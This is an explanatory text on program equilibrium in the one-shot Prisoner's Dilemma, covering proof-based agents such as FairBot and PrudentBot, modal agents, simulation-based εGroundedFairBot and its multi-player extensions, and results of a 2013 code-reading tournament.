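Barasz and colleagues expected some readers to see it as a virtue that FairBot cooperates even with programs that trust it blindly. They think this intuition comes from picturing the programs as people. Their counterexample is a person with a cold who can stay at home and protect their friends, or go out and spread the virus. The virus has a "choice" too, because it could mutate and put the person in hospital, with a small chance of a full outbreak there, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays the part of CooperateBot. Going out counts as cooperating with the virus, but few people would feel obliged to infect their friends just because it didn't mutate.

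Barasz and colleagues admit that the example is facetious, but they have a serious reason for it: things in the world aren't labeled as players or non-players. In their online announcement of the paper, they add that any natural process that doesn't predict our actions can count as a CooperateBot or a DefectBot. They don't want a program to make concessions to rocks for not falling on it.

A virus that could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly might be worth negotiating with. Someone who cared about viruses as much as about their friends would also treat them differently, but the payoffs would then no longer form a Prisoner's Dilemma. This also answers the moral objection to exploiting a trusting opponent. The payoffs already include everything a player cares about, so a player who dislikes exploiting such an opponent does not get 3 for doing it.

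A commenter on the announcement gave a different reason to worry about FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot. In a population of FairBots, a CooperateBot earns as much as a FairBot does, so CooperateBots can become common by chance, and DefectBots can then exploit them. The commenter doubted that a population of PrudentBots would be much safer, because PrudentBots fail to punish most kinds of exploitable program.

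### The two checks

PrudentBot works as follows:

```
PrudentBot(opponent):
    if PA proves that opponent(PrudentBot) = C
       and PA+1 proves that opponent(DefectBot) = D:
        play C
    else:
        play D
```

PA is Peano Arithmetic, and PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. Here, the cooperation check means the condition about PrudentBot itself, and the punishment check means the condition about DefectBot.

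PrudentBot uses the same cooperation check as FairBot, so it is sound for the same reason. CooperateBot passes this check but fails the punishment check, because it cooperates with DefectBot and PA+1, which proves nothing false, cannot prove that it defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot and earns 3.

PrudentBot's defection against CooperateBot is a false rejection, since CooperateBot cooperates, but PrudentBot hasn't misjudged its opponent. It defects even though there is a proof that CooperateBot will cooperate. DUPOC(k) also defects against CooperateBot when its budget is too small, but only because it doesn't find the proof.

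A test like this has to consider some match other than the present one. Suppose a program's test uses only proofs about what its opponent will do in the present match, and PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot. FairBot finds that proof and cooperates. PA can then prove that FairBot cooperates, just as it can for CooperateBot, so the test gives the same result for both. Barasz and colleagues conclude that no such program can provably cooperate with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot.

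Readers of the announcement proposed several programs that try to do without DefectBot. One first searches for a proof that it defects while its opponent cooperates. If it finds one, it defects, and otherwise it behaves like FairBot. But FairBot defects against this program, because PA cannot prove that the first search fails.

### Why the punishment check uses a stronger system

FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can't prove that no such proof exists, because that would prove its own consistency. PA+1 can prove this, so it proves that both FairBot and PrudentBot defect against DefectBot.

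PrudentBot and FairBot then cooperate by nearly the same argument as two FairBots:

1. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot.
2. PA can verify that this proof exists, so PA proves that FairBot passes the punishment check.
3. PA therefore proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot if there is a proof that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot.
4. FairBot's code gives the converse: FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that PrudentBot does.
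5. Löb's theorem turns these two implications into a proof that both cooperate.

The same proof, with a second PrudentBot in place of FairBot, shows that two copies of PrudentBot cooperate. If both checks used PA, step 1 would fail, and PrudentBot would defect against FairBot and against a copy of itself.

Using an even stronger system for the punishment check lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs. In the discussion of the announcement, Barasz and colleagues consider a PrudentBot that uses PA and PA+1 against another that uses PA+1 and PA+2. To cooperate with the second program, the first has to prove that a search in PA+1 fails. That requires the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 can't prove. Both programs defect, although each would have cooperated with a copy of itself. Barasz and colleagues would rather submit a PrudentBot that uses PA for the cooperation check and PA+N, for some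 large N, for the punishment check. With N = 100, it cooperates with the original PrudentBot and with one that uses PA+99 and PA+1000. The change doesn't make PrudentBot less safe, because soundness depends only on the cooperation check.

The punishment check can also be too strict when the opponent acts randomly. εGroundedFairBot cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result, so it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. A PrudentBot that requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot with certainty will therefore defect against εGroundedFairBot. With ε = 0.05, PrudentBot then earns an average of 0.15 and εGroundedFairBot loses an average of 0.05, whereas mutual cooperation would have given each 2.

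*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) therefore uses a PrudentBot that requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, the two programs cooperate. If ε is also at most 2/3, any two of the following programs cooperate and are in equilibrium: this PrudentBot, εGroundedFairBot, and versions of DUPOC and CIMCIC with no limit on proof length.

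### What it costs to exploit CooperateBot

TitForTatBot copies its opponent's move against CooperateBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, and both earn 0. FairBot and TitForTatBot cooperate and earn 2 each.

Another commenter on the announcement extended this idea to a series of programs. Level 0 is CooperateBot, and each later level runs its opponent against the level below and copies the opponent's move, which makes TitForTatBot level 1. PrudentBot earns 3 against level 0 and nothing against any other level, while FairBot earns 2 against every level.

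No sound program that defects against CooperateBot (level 0) can avoid this loss. Level 1 copies the defection, so the program must defect against level 1 to remain sound. Level 2 then copies that defection, and so on through the series. To cooperate with any later level, a program must either cooperate with CooperateBot or let some level exploit it.

Barasz and colleagues replied that they would accept the loss unless programs at the later levels were more common than CooperateBots, which they regard as occurring naturally. With the payoffs used here, however, PrudentBot does better than FairBot by 1 against each CooperateBot and worse by 2 against each program at a later level, so it comes out ahead only if CooperateBots outnumber those programs by more than two to one.

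PrudentBot also misses some chances to exploit its opponent. A program that defects against DefectBot but cooperates with everyone else passes both checks, so PrudentBot cooperates and earns 2, although defecting would have earned 3.

### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a class that Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on which statements about its opponent's moves have proofs. These statements may concern the opponent's move against the agent itself or against a fixed list of simpler modal agents, such as DefectBot. With □p for "PA proves p", the two programs are:

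FairBot(X) = C if and only if □[X(FairBot) = C]

PrudentBot(X) = C if and only if □[X(PrudentBot) = C] and □[if PA is consistent, then X(DefectBot) = D]

The last □ stands for a proof in PA+1, because proving a statement with an extra axiom is equivalent to proving that the axiom implies the statement.

A modal agent's definition can mention a move only inside a □, so the agent can respond to a proof that its opponent cooperates but not to the cooperation itself. CooperateBot and DefectBot are modal agents that need no proofs. CliqueBot isn't a modal agent. A modal agent treats two programs alike whenever PA proves that they always make the same moves, but CliqueBot can treat two such programs differently because their texts differ.

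Any match between two modal agents can be computed without searching for proofs, by filling in a table level by level. At level 0, every □ counts as true, as if PA were inconsistent and proved everything. At each higher level, □p counts as true if p was true at all the levels below. "PA is consistent" therefore counts as false at level 0 and as true from level 1 onwards. Each level depends only on the levels below it, so the table can be filled in only one way. An agent's actual move is the one its row settles on.

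| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot against DefectBot** | C | D | D | D |
| **PrudentBot against DefectBot** | C | D | D | D |
| **PrudentBot against CooperateBot** | C | C | D | D |
| **PrudentBot against FairBot** | C | C | C | C |

The rows also show which system can prove each result. PA proves a move only if the row shows it at every level, PA+1 only if it appears from level 1 onwards, and PA+2 only if it appears from level 2 onwards. So PA proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot, but only PA+2 and stronger systems prove that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.

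The values in every row eventually stop changing. A □ can change from true to false but never back, because a statement that is false at one level makes its □ false at every higher level. If no □ changes between one level and the next, none will change after that. So in a calculation with ten □s, counting those in the matches against simpler agents, the values stop changing by level 10.

Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, two of the paper's authors, wrote a program that computes these matches. The group found PrudentBot only after they had this program. Their best earlier candidate, Masquerade, did not cooperate with the original FairBot.

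### An opponent that waits

Modal agents still make errors against each other, even though an outsider can compute the result of every match. Barasz and colleagues show this with a family of modal agents called WaitFairBot, one for each whole number K. WaitFairBot_K cooperates with X if PA+K is consistent and PA+K proves that X cooperates with WaitFairBot_K. PA+K is consistent, so the first condition always holds. But PA+K can't prove its own consistency, so neither it nor any weaker system in the series can prove that WaitFairBot_K cooperates with anyone.

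Let X be any modal agent that defects against DefectBot, and choose K large enough that X's row in that match has settled on D by level K. The table then gives the result:

1. "PA+K is consistent" counts as false at every level up to K, so at those levels WaitFairBot_K defects against everybody, just as DefectBot does.
2. X's move at level K depends only on lower levels, where WaitFairBot_K and DefectBot make the same moves. X therefore defects against WaitFairBot_K at level K.
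3. Above level K, WaitFairBot_K cooperates only if X cooperated at every level from K up to the one below. X defected at level K, so WaitFairBot_K defects at all the higher levels too.

Every modal agent X that defects against DefectBot thus fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K once K is large enough. For FairBot and PrudentBot, K = 1 is enough. If X is sound, it also defects, and both earn 0.

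A program that reads its opponent's text can avoid this. Suppose it cooperates if the text is WaitFairBot_K's and otherwise behaves like PrudentBot. Its cooperation with WaitFairBot_K is easy to prove in PA, so WaitFairBot_K cooperates too, and both earn 2. WaitFairBot_K therefore defects against the modal agents because they reject it.

Cooperating by default with opponents that are hard to analyse would not be a good fix. Barasz and colleagues point out that WaitFairBot has a counterpart, WaitDefectBot. Every modal agent fails to tell some pair of these programs apart, although it should cooperate with one and defect against the other.

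An opponent can use very strong proof systems without causing this trouble. The same discussion describes a FairBot variant that alternates between looking for a proof that its opponent cooperates and a proof that its opponent defects, using stronger and stronger systems, and acts on the first proof it finds. FairBot and PrudentBot both cooperate with this variant because an early proof settles what it does, so the later searches don't matter.

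### Opponents that look at other matches

TrollBot is a modal agent that cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. No sound program cooperates with DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against every sound program. CooperateBot earns 2 from TrollBot and loses 1 to DefectBot, for a total of 1, while PrudentBot earns 0 from each.

TrollBot is an example of a general result. Barasz and colleagues state that if two modal agents make different moves against any modal agent, some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. An agent can therefore lose points in one match because it played well in another.

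A reader of the announcement found another conflict, which is that no modal agent can get both FairBot and UnfairBot to cooperate. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and UnfairBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent defects against it. At level 0 every □ counts as true, so a modal agent makes the same move there against every opponent. PA can prove that the agent makes a move only if the agent makes it at every level, including level 0. PA can therefore prove that a given modal agent cooperates with some opponents or that it defects against some opponents, but not both.

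JustBot has a different weakness. It cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, without checking how X will treat JustBot. An opponent can exploit this by playing C if the other program's text is exactly FairBot's and D otherwise. JustBot finds a proof that this opponent cooperates with FairBot, so it plays C and earns −1. FairBot cooperates with the same opponent and earns 2.

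No modal agent can exploit JustBot. JustBot and FairBot look for the same proof, so they make the same move against every opponent, and a modal agent must treat them alike. If JustBot cooperates with a modal agent, that agent cooperates with FairBot and therefore with JustBot. JustBot's test is sound against modal agents, but a single opponent that reads program text can exploit JustBot. PrudentBot also looks at another match, but it avoids this danger because it uses the result only as a reason to reject an opponent.

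### Why no program is best

No program earns the most possible against every opponent, because an opponent can single out any one program for defection. TrollBot and the general result behind it show that restricting the game to modal agents doesn't remove the problem. Averaging over many opponents doesn't remove it either, since most of them might cooperate only with a program that has one particular source code. That program would then outscore PrudentBot, however bad its test was.

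Mixing several programs at random does not always help either. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* (Mennen, 2017) considers matching pennies, where one player wins if the two moves match and the other wins if they differ. For any finite set of modal agents one player might use, the other player has a modal agent that beats them all. Because modal agents can be listed one after another, any random mixture puts nearly all its probability on some finite set, and an opponent that beats this set wins nearly every time. So when players choose modal agents to play this game for them, there is no Nash equilibrium, even if they can choose at random.

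Barasz and colleagues still consider PrudentBot good enough for the modal agents that one might expect to meet. They leave open whether a best program can be usefully defined, perhaps in a larger class where programs can make statements about all opponents at once. PrudentBot's advantage over FairBot therefore depends on how many opponents cooperate unconditionally and how many treat a program the way it treats unconditional cooperators.

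### PrudentBot with a proof budget

LaVictoire and colleagues expected all their theorems to hold for programs with limited searches, given the right parameters. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem confirmed this for FairBot, but in 2022 Critch and colleagues listed the existence of a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem. They also suggested studying how PrudentBot would fare in a population if its additional search reduced its payoff.

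Duclaux and colleagues defined PrudentBot(k) in 2026. It cooperates if it finds two proofs of at most k symbols, one that its opponent cooperates with it and one that its opponent defects against DefectBot. It is sound at every budget, and it exploits CooperateBot.

It is not known whether PrudentBot(k) cooperates with a copy of itself. To cooperate, it needs a proof that the copy defects against DefectBot. The copy defects because its own search, also limited to k symbols, finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PrudentBot(k) must therefore prove within k symbols that a search of up to k symbols fails, and whether it can do so depends on the bounded consistency problem. The unbounded PrudentBot solves the same problem by using PA+1 instead of PA, but the bounded program has no stronger system to use.

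Duclaux and colleagues worked out its matches against fourteen programs, counting its own copy. Six of them depend on whether proofs of this kind fit within the budget:

| Opponent of PrudentBot(k) | If the proofs don't fit | If the proofs fit |
|---|---|---|
| **Its own copy** | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| **DUPOC(k)** | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| **CIMCIC(k)** | Both defect | Both cooperate |
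| **EBot** | PrudentBot(k) exploits it | Both cooperate |
| **CUPOD(k)** | PrudentBot(k) exploits it | Both defect |
| **DIMDID(k)** | PrudentBot(k) exploits it | Both defect |

If the proofs don't fit, PrudentBot(k) defects against all fourteen programs in this group, just as DefectBot would. DUPOC(k) avoids this risk with its own copy, because the two copies cooperate without having to prove that any search fails.

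Giving only the punishment check a larger budget would let it find the missing proof, since Pudlák's bound guarantees one whose length is at most a polynomial in k. For two copies to cooperate, each would also have to prove, within the smaller budget of its cooperation check, that the other's longer search will succeed.

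## Running the opponent and copying what it does

A program can determine what its opponent will do by running it, without proving anything. Two programs that each ran the other and copied the result would never finish, so εGroundedFairBot cooperates at once with a small probability ε and copies its opponent the rest of the time. Two copies of it halt with probability one and always cooperate. It cooperates with DefectBot in a fraction ε of matches, but an opponent gains by defecting against it only if ε is above 2/3. It errs in about half of its matches against its contrary program.

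### Why plain simulation never ends

Suppose program X only runs its opponent, Y(X), and plays the same action. X classifies CooperateBot and DefectBot correctly after one simulation each. As Oesterheld told Filan, X would also do well if its author published it before the other player wrote a program, because the other player would then do best to write one that cooperates with X.

If both players submit X, neither program ever makes a move, because each run has to wait for another to finish. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both satisfy the instruction to copy the opponent, but the programs never reach either outcome.

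A deterministic program X can't end the regress by stopping at a chosen depth. Every simulated X gets the same input as the X in the match, so it runs its opponent either at every depth or at none. Howard's limit of N steps ends the regress, but both copies play D when time runs out. If they played C instead, they would cooperate, but a defector could earn 3 by wasting N steps before playing D.

### A random way out

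In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld solved the problem with a random draw:

```
εGroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        play C
    otherwise:
        run opponent(εGroundedFairBot) and play its action
```

Each run makes a new draw, so one eventually cooperates without running its opponent. When two copies meet, the chance that the chain of simulations goes beyond n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1, this is about 0.5% for 50 runs and about 1 in 38,000 for 100. The chance approaches zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability one, although no fixed number of runs is certain to be enough.

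The expected number of runs is 1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + …, which equals 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, each player's program needs ten runs on average, one in the match itself and nine in simulations.

The deepest run plays C, the run above it copies that C, and so on up to the match. The random draws determine how long this takes but not the result, so two copies always cooperate. They don't need identical text, because neither examines the other's code. They don't need the same ε either, and one can have ε = 0.

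Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat. The deepest simulation, which cooperates without simulating further, is like the first round of a repeated game, and the actual match is like the last round. *Robust program equilibrium* turns other repeated-game strategies into programs in the same way, and these programs inherit properties of the original strategies. For example, εGroundedFairBot loses to DefectBot only when it cooperates without simulating its opponent, just as tit for tat loses to a constant defector only in the first round.

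### What a defector can gain

DefectBot earns 3 against εGroundedFairBot in a fraction ε of matches and 0 in the rest. With ε = 0.1, DefectBot earns an average of 0.3 per match and εGroundedFairBot loses an average of 0.1.

Now suppose the opponent cooperates with probability q. The simulated opponent runs the same code on the same input, so it also cooperates with probability q. εGroundedFairBot therefore cooperates with probability

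p = ε + (1 − ε)q.

With the payoffs used here, a player gains 3 if the other cooperates and pays 1 for cooperating itself. The opponent's average payoff is therefore 3p − q, which equals

3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

If ε is below 2/3, the opponent's expected payoff increases with q, so it does best by always cooperating, which earns 2. At ε = 2/3 it earns 2 whatever it does, and above 2/3 DefectBot earns more than 2. The threshold is 2/3 because defecting raises the opponent's payoff by 1 but, with probability 1 − ε, forfeits the 3 it would have gained from εGroundedFairBot's cooperation. So two copies of εGroundedFairBot are in equilibrium when 0 < ε ≤ 2/3.

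This cooperative equilibrium doesn't require a sound test, unlike one between two copies of a deterministic program. εGroundedFairBot sometimes accepts a defector, but the average gain is too small to make submitting one worthwhile.

The program never rejects an opponent that is certain to cooperate. If the opponent randomises, both errors occur, because the simulation and the match can turn out differently. Against an opponent that tosses a fair coin, with ε = 0.1, the program cooperates 55% of the time. The opponent exploits the program in 27.5% of matches, and the program defects against a cooperating opponent in 22.5%.

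### The contrary program

The contrary program runs εGroundedFairBot on the contrary program's own text and plays the opposite of the action εGroundedFairBot returns. The figures for this match are an original calculation, not a published result, and assume that every run makes independent random draws.

Let x be the probability that εGroundedFairBot cooperates, and y the probability that the contrary program does. The contrary program reverses the result of a fresh run of εGroundedFairBot, so

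y = 1 − x.

εGroundedFairBot cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies a fresh run of the contrary program, so

x = ε + (1 − ε)y.

Solving the two equations gives x = 1/(2 − ε) and y = (1 − ε)/(2 − ε). With ε = 0.1, these are about 0.53 and 0.47, and the four outcomes have these probabilities:

| | Contrary program plays C | Contrary program plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **εGroundedFairBot plays C** | 25% | 28% (false acceptance) |
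| **εGroundedFairBot plays D** | 22% (false rejection) | 25% |

The contrary program always predicts a deterministic tester correctly, so the tester always errs. With εGroundedFairBot, the contrary program predicts a run whose random draws differ from those in the match, so it contradicts εGroundedFairBot only about half the time.

The contrary program also earns less than any program that always cooperates with εGroundedFairBot, with an average payoff of about 1.11 instead of 2. εGroundedFairBot averages about 0.89 against the contrary program.

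If ε is below 1/2, no opponent can calculate εGroundedFairBot's exact probability of cooperating and then play D if it is at least 1/2 and C otherwise. If the opponent played D, εGroundedFairBot would cooperate with probability ε, so the opponent should have played C. If the opponent played C, εGroundedFairBot would be certain to cooperate, so the opponent should have played D. Such a program does work against testers that toss a limited number of coins.

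### Meeting programs that search for proofs

Oesterheld's proof that εGroundedFairBot and DUPOC cooperate, when DUPOC has no limit on proof length, has three steps:

1. If DUPOC cooperates, so does εGroundedFairBot, because it either cooperates outright or copies DUPOC. This is provable from its code.
2. If there is a proof that εGroundedFairBot cooperates, DUPOC cooperates.
3. Together, these show that if there is a proof that εGroundedFairBot cooperates, it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so DUPOC finds it and both cooperate.

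CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem here, because step 1, with CIMCIC in DUPOC's place, is already the proof it looks for.

Peano Arithmetic has no random numbers, so Oesterheld's note treats εGroundedFairBot as a deterministic program that receives an endless string of random bits. For ε = 1/1,024, it cooperates outright if the first ten bits are all 0. The proofs then cover only two cases, strings that start with ten zeros and strings that don't.

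CliqueBot rejects all these programs, as it rejects every text but its own, and εGroundedFairBot copies its defection with probability 1 − ε.

The note doesn't cover CUPOD(k) against εGroundedFairBot, but the definitions determine the outcome of one version of that match. If CUPOD(k) defects only when it proves that its opponent is certain to defect, it never defects against εGroundedFairBot, which always has some chance of cooperating. Both therefore cooperate at every budget, even though two copies of CUPOD(k) defect against each other when k is large. If CUPOD(k) instead looks for a proof that its opponent defects with probability at least 1 − ε, the bounded version of Löb's theorem applies again, and CUPOD(k) defects once k is large enough.

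These results ignore computing time. To copy DUPOC(k), εGroundedFairBot has to run its proof search, which may be very long.

### The cost of a small ε

A smaller ε makes the program cooperate with defectors less often but lengthens the chain of simulations. Filan thinks this is wasteful, because the programs simulate each other many times and always reach the same answer, whereas two proof-based programs need only one proof. Oesterheld agrees, and suggests that a clever compiler could avoid most of the work. It could recognise that the two programs will call each other until one of them stops, draw the number of calls at random, and work out the result directly. For two copies of εGroundedFairBot, the last call returns C and every earlier call copies it, so the compiler could output C without running any simulations. It would need to recognise only a few such patterns, so it wouldn't need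 a general proof search.

The shortcut does not help when the opponent allows too little time for its own simulation. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post about alternatives to simulation, describes BudgetBot, which runs its opponent for up to one second, copies the result if it gets one, and otherwise defects. BudgetBot may therefore defect against εGroundedFairBot even though both would cooperate given more time. The last column below assumes that one second is enough for 50 runs of εGroundedFairBot.

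| ε | Average runs per player when two copies meet | DefectBot's average payoff | BudgetBot runs out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.03 | 61% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.003 | 95% |

At ε = 0.001, εGroundedFairBot almost never cooperates with DefectBot, but it also loses nearly all cooperation with BudgetBot. BudgetBot usually times out and defects, and εGroundedFairBot copies the defection, so the rejection is self-fulfilling.

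A commenter on the post suggested giving each program a fixed allowance of steps, part of which it could pass on to the programs it simulates. This would limit the total number of steps, but it wouldn't determine what a program should do when its allowance runs out.

### Opponents that notice a simulation

An opponent that could tell a simulation from the match could exploit εGroundedFairBot by cooperating in simulations and defecting in the match. εGroundedFairBot would then always cooperate, and the opponent would always earn 3. The calculation of what a defector can gain assumes that the opponent can't tell the difference. This holds if a program's move depends only on the other player's code and fresh random draws, because εGroundedFairBot shows the simulated opponent the same code that the opponent sees in the match. It fails if the programming language lets a program check a clock or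 see which program called it, as some contest entrants have discovered.

Tests that run the opponent against some other program are easier to detect. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* tries a program that cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot. The program needs only two nested calls against εGroundedFairBot, but an opponent can defeat it by checking whether the other player ignores its input, for example by calling that player with an empty input. CooperateBot still returns C, so the opponent cooperates with it and passes the test. A program that tries to run its input crashes, and the opponent defects.

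The post's next method edits the opponent's code instead of running it. The tester replaces every call that runs the tester on the opponent's own code with the answer C, then checks whether the edited opponent can still defect. εGroundedFairBot passes because after the edit it plays C whatever it draws. The tester must not change the opponent's other simulations. If it replaced a call that runs the tester on DefectBot's code, a program that cooperates only with testers that cooperate with DefectBot would pass and then defect.

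The edited test makes both kinds of error. It rejects its own copy because the copy never runs its opponent. That leaves nothing to replace, and the analysis can't determine what the copy will do. The test also accepts BudgetBot, which has nothing slow left to run after the edit. In the match, BudgetBot has to run the tester's full analysis, so it may time out and defect while the tester cooperates. The post presents the approach as a failure because of these two errors.

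### Cooperation with CooperateBot

Like FairBot, εGroundedFairBot cooperates with CooperateBot. Filan finds this sad, because the world contains far more objects than strategic agents.

Oesterheld replies that whether to exploit a CooperateBot depends on who wrote it. A program can safely exploit a rock with "cooperate" written on it, but an author who knows the field may have chosen CooperateBot at random from the series that begins with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, in which each program punishes defection against the one before it.

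This plan gives the same threshold as εGroundedFairBot. Suppose the author submits level j with probability ε(1 − ε)ʲ, where level 0 is CooperateBot. Defecting against one level gains 1 there but loses 3 at the next level, which is 1 − ε times as likely. Defection is therefore worthwhile only if ε is above 2/3.

Oesterheld adds that people consider tit for tat a reasonable strategy even though it also cooperates with unconditional cooperators. In a repeated game, however, a player who suspects that the other isn't responding to its moves can defect once to check, which a program in a one-shot game can't do.

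A program could instead test whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program itself defected. Filan doubts that this test has a clear meaning in a simulation, since a version that defects would have different code and so be a different program. Oesterheld suggested that the test would be clearer in games where programs can run each other but can't read each other's code, because the program could then replace each call to itself with a fixed action. A simpler fix is to defect against any opponent that never reads its input. Oesterheld expects checks like this to help in a tournament but calls them hacky.

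### Three or more players

With three players, a program might want to run both of the others. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* why this fails. Each program that doesn't stop immediately starts two more, so the simulations multiply faster than they end if ε is below 1/2. Let h be the probability that a run ever finishes. Then

h = ε + (1 − ε)h²,

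because the run either stops at once or needs both of its simulations to finish. The smaller solution, ε/(1 − ε), is the one that applies. With ε = 0.1, only one run in nine ever finishes.

In some games, running one of the other players is enough to sustain cooperation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator adds 1 to everyone's payoff and each defector adds 2 to its own. Every program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise runs one of the other two players, chosen at random, and copies its move. If one player switches to DefectBot, each of the others defects with probability (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), which is about 0.82 when ε = 0.1. The defector then gains 1 from its own move but loses about 1.64 from theirs. Switching raises a player's payoff only if ε is above 1/3.

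Copying a random player doesn't work when punishment has to target the right player. In another of the paper's games, players 2 and 3 can each give everyone 3 or keep 8 for themselves. Player 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. If player 1's program runs only player 2's program and the result is defection, that result doesn't show whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

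Cooper and colleagues solved both problems by giving each program an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the first number is below ε, the program acts immediately. Otherwise, it runs all the players, including itself, on the same list with the first number removed, then with the first two removed, and so on until the first remaining number is below ε.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and the list starts 0.7, 0.4, 0.05. On the list that starts with 0.05, every player acts without running anything. On the list that starts with 0.4, every player responds to those actions. The program in the match receives both sets of actions before it moves, so the simulations work like the first two rounds of a repeated game and the match is the third. Every simulation stops at 0.05, however many players there are, and no program can detect whether its list has been shortened. A program can also use the full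 history to identify who defected first, whereas εGroundedFairBot receives only one earlier move.

The number of simulations still multiplies at each level, but most are repeats. If the programs store and reuse their results, the expected running time is finite and grows as a polynomial in 1/ε. Without storage, the expected running time is infinite if at least two programs have ε below 1/2, even though the programs halt with probability one.

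### Shared and private random numbers

If all the programs in a match receive the same list of random numbers, simulation can achieve as much as comparing texts. Cooper and colleagues proved that, for small enough ε, these programs can reach any average payoffs that the players could get by coordinating their actions, provided each player gets more than it could secure against hostile opponents. The programs also have to punish any player whose move depends on private random numbers.

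Filan objected that this again requires players to agree on details beforehand, since there are many public sources of random numbers and many ways to use them. Oesterheld accepted this as a drawback of the new design, one that εGroundedFairBot doesn't have. But small disagreements don't break the design. If players choose different values of ε, the programs still halt when a random number falls below all of those values, although the match no longer corresponds exactly to a repeated game.

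When each program has only a private list, it has to use that list to simulate all the other programs. The simulated players respond to each other consistently, but the real players may be responding to different histories. One program may detect a defection and punish it while another detects none.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with three pirates who share 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate can instead defect and take 14, or hire a lawyer. One lawyer can't stop a defector, but if two pirates hire a lawyer, everybody gets 9. With a shared list, the pirates can cooperate in equilibrium, because as soon as one defects, the other two can hire lawyers together.

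Suppose the lists are private and one pirate uses a random number to defect with probability 3/4. The other two simulate it, and each independently detects the defection with probability at most 3/4. The defector averages 10.75 if they respond with lawyers and about 10.66 if they respond by defecting. Both are more than the 10 it would get under full cooperation, so full cooperation isn't an equilibrium.

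More sophisticated simulation doesn't solve this. Cooper and colleagues call a program simulationist if it uses the other players' code only by running it, with the submitted programs or other simulationist programs as input. They proved that when random numbers are private, simulationist programs can't sustain full cooperation among the pirates unless they punish others by refusing to halt, but Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can.

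Other simulationist programs can do better than this design in some games. In one example, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Sending doubles the money, and player 2 can keep all $6 or return $4. Player 2 submits a program that always returns the $4 and never runs its opponent. Player 1's program can run player 2's program twice with independent random numbers and send the money only if player 2's program returns the $4 both times.

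Running player 2's program once would not be enough. If it kept everything a quarter of the time, it would pass a single check with probability 3/4 and average $2.25, more than the $2 it would get by always being fair. With two checks, its average would fall to about $1.69.

Private random numbers are enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here, because each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other does. For such games, Cooper and colleagues proved that their programs can reach any payoffs that independent choices allow, provided each player gets more than it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent. In some equilibria the payoffs are unequal. For example, one player might always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60% of the time, for average payoffs of 0.8 and 2.4. Oesterheld has mixed feelings about such results, because they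 allow many bad outcomes as well as good ones, and because players with more equilibria to choose from are less likely to settle on the same one.

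## Tests written by contestants and by language models

In 2013, 21 people entered programs in a one-shot tournament where every program could read its opponent's code. The three highest scorers ignored the code and moved at random. Entries that did test their opponents accepted defectors, refused cooperators or crashed, sometimes because another entrant had planned for the test. Language models have since predicted programs' behavior with up to 88% accuracy, but a test that relies on a model's reading of code is not guaranteed to be sound or complete.

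### The 2013 tournament

Alex Mennen ran the tournament on the online forum LessWrong. Each entrant submitted a function in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp. The function received the opponent's source code and returned C or D. Every program played one round against each of the other 20. The rules banned reading files, so a program that needed its own text had to reproduce it by quining. The prize was half a bitcoin, then worth about $50.

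A program earned 3 points for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Cooperating lowered a program's own score by 1 point and raised its opponent's by 2. Each program had 10 seconds to move. If it ran out of time, crashed or returned anything but C or D, it received the score for cooperating, and its opponent received the score for playing against a defector. Mennen chose this rule so that nobody would gain by stalling or by making an opponent stall.

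*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) lists Margaret Sy first with 39 points, followed by rpglover64 with 38 and THE BLACK KNIGHT with 36. Sy's program defected with probability 80%, and the other two programs cooperated or defected with equal probability.

### How much of the result was luck

A program that chooses its move at random is hard to test by running it. A tester that runs Sy's program once and copies the result cooperates 20% of the time, and Sy's program defects in four out of five of the matches where the tester cooperates. Sy's program averages 1.2 points against this tester, where DefectBot would earn 1 and CooperateBot would earn 2.

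Sy was also lucky. It would be expected to cooperate about four times in 20 matches, but it did so only once, which added about 3 points to its score. The chance of cooperating at most once is about 7%. Three entries that behaved identically, always cooperating, scored 24, 26 and 28.

A commenter on *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores:

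| Entrant | Official score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Quinn | 33 | 37.08 |
| selbram | 34 | 36.15 |
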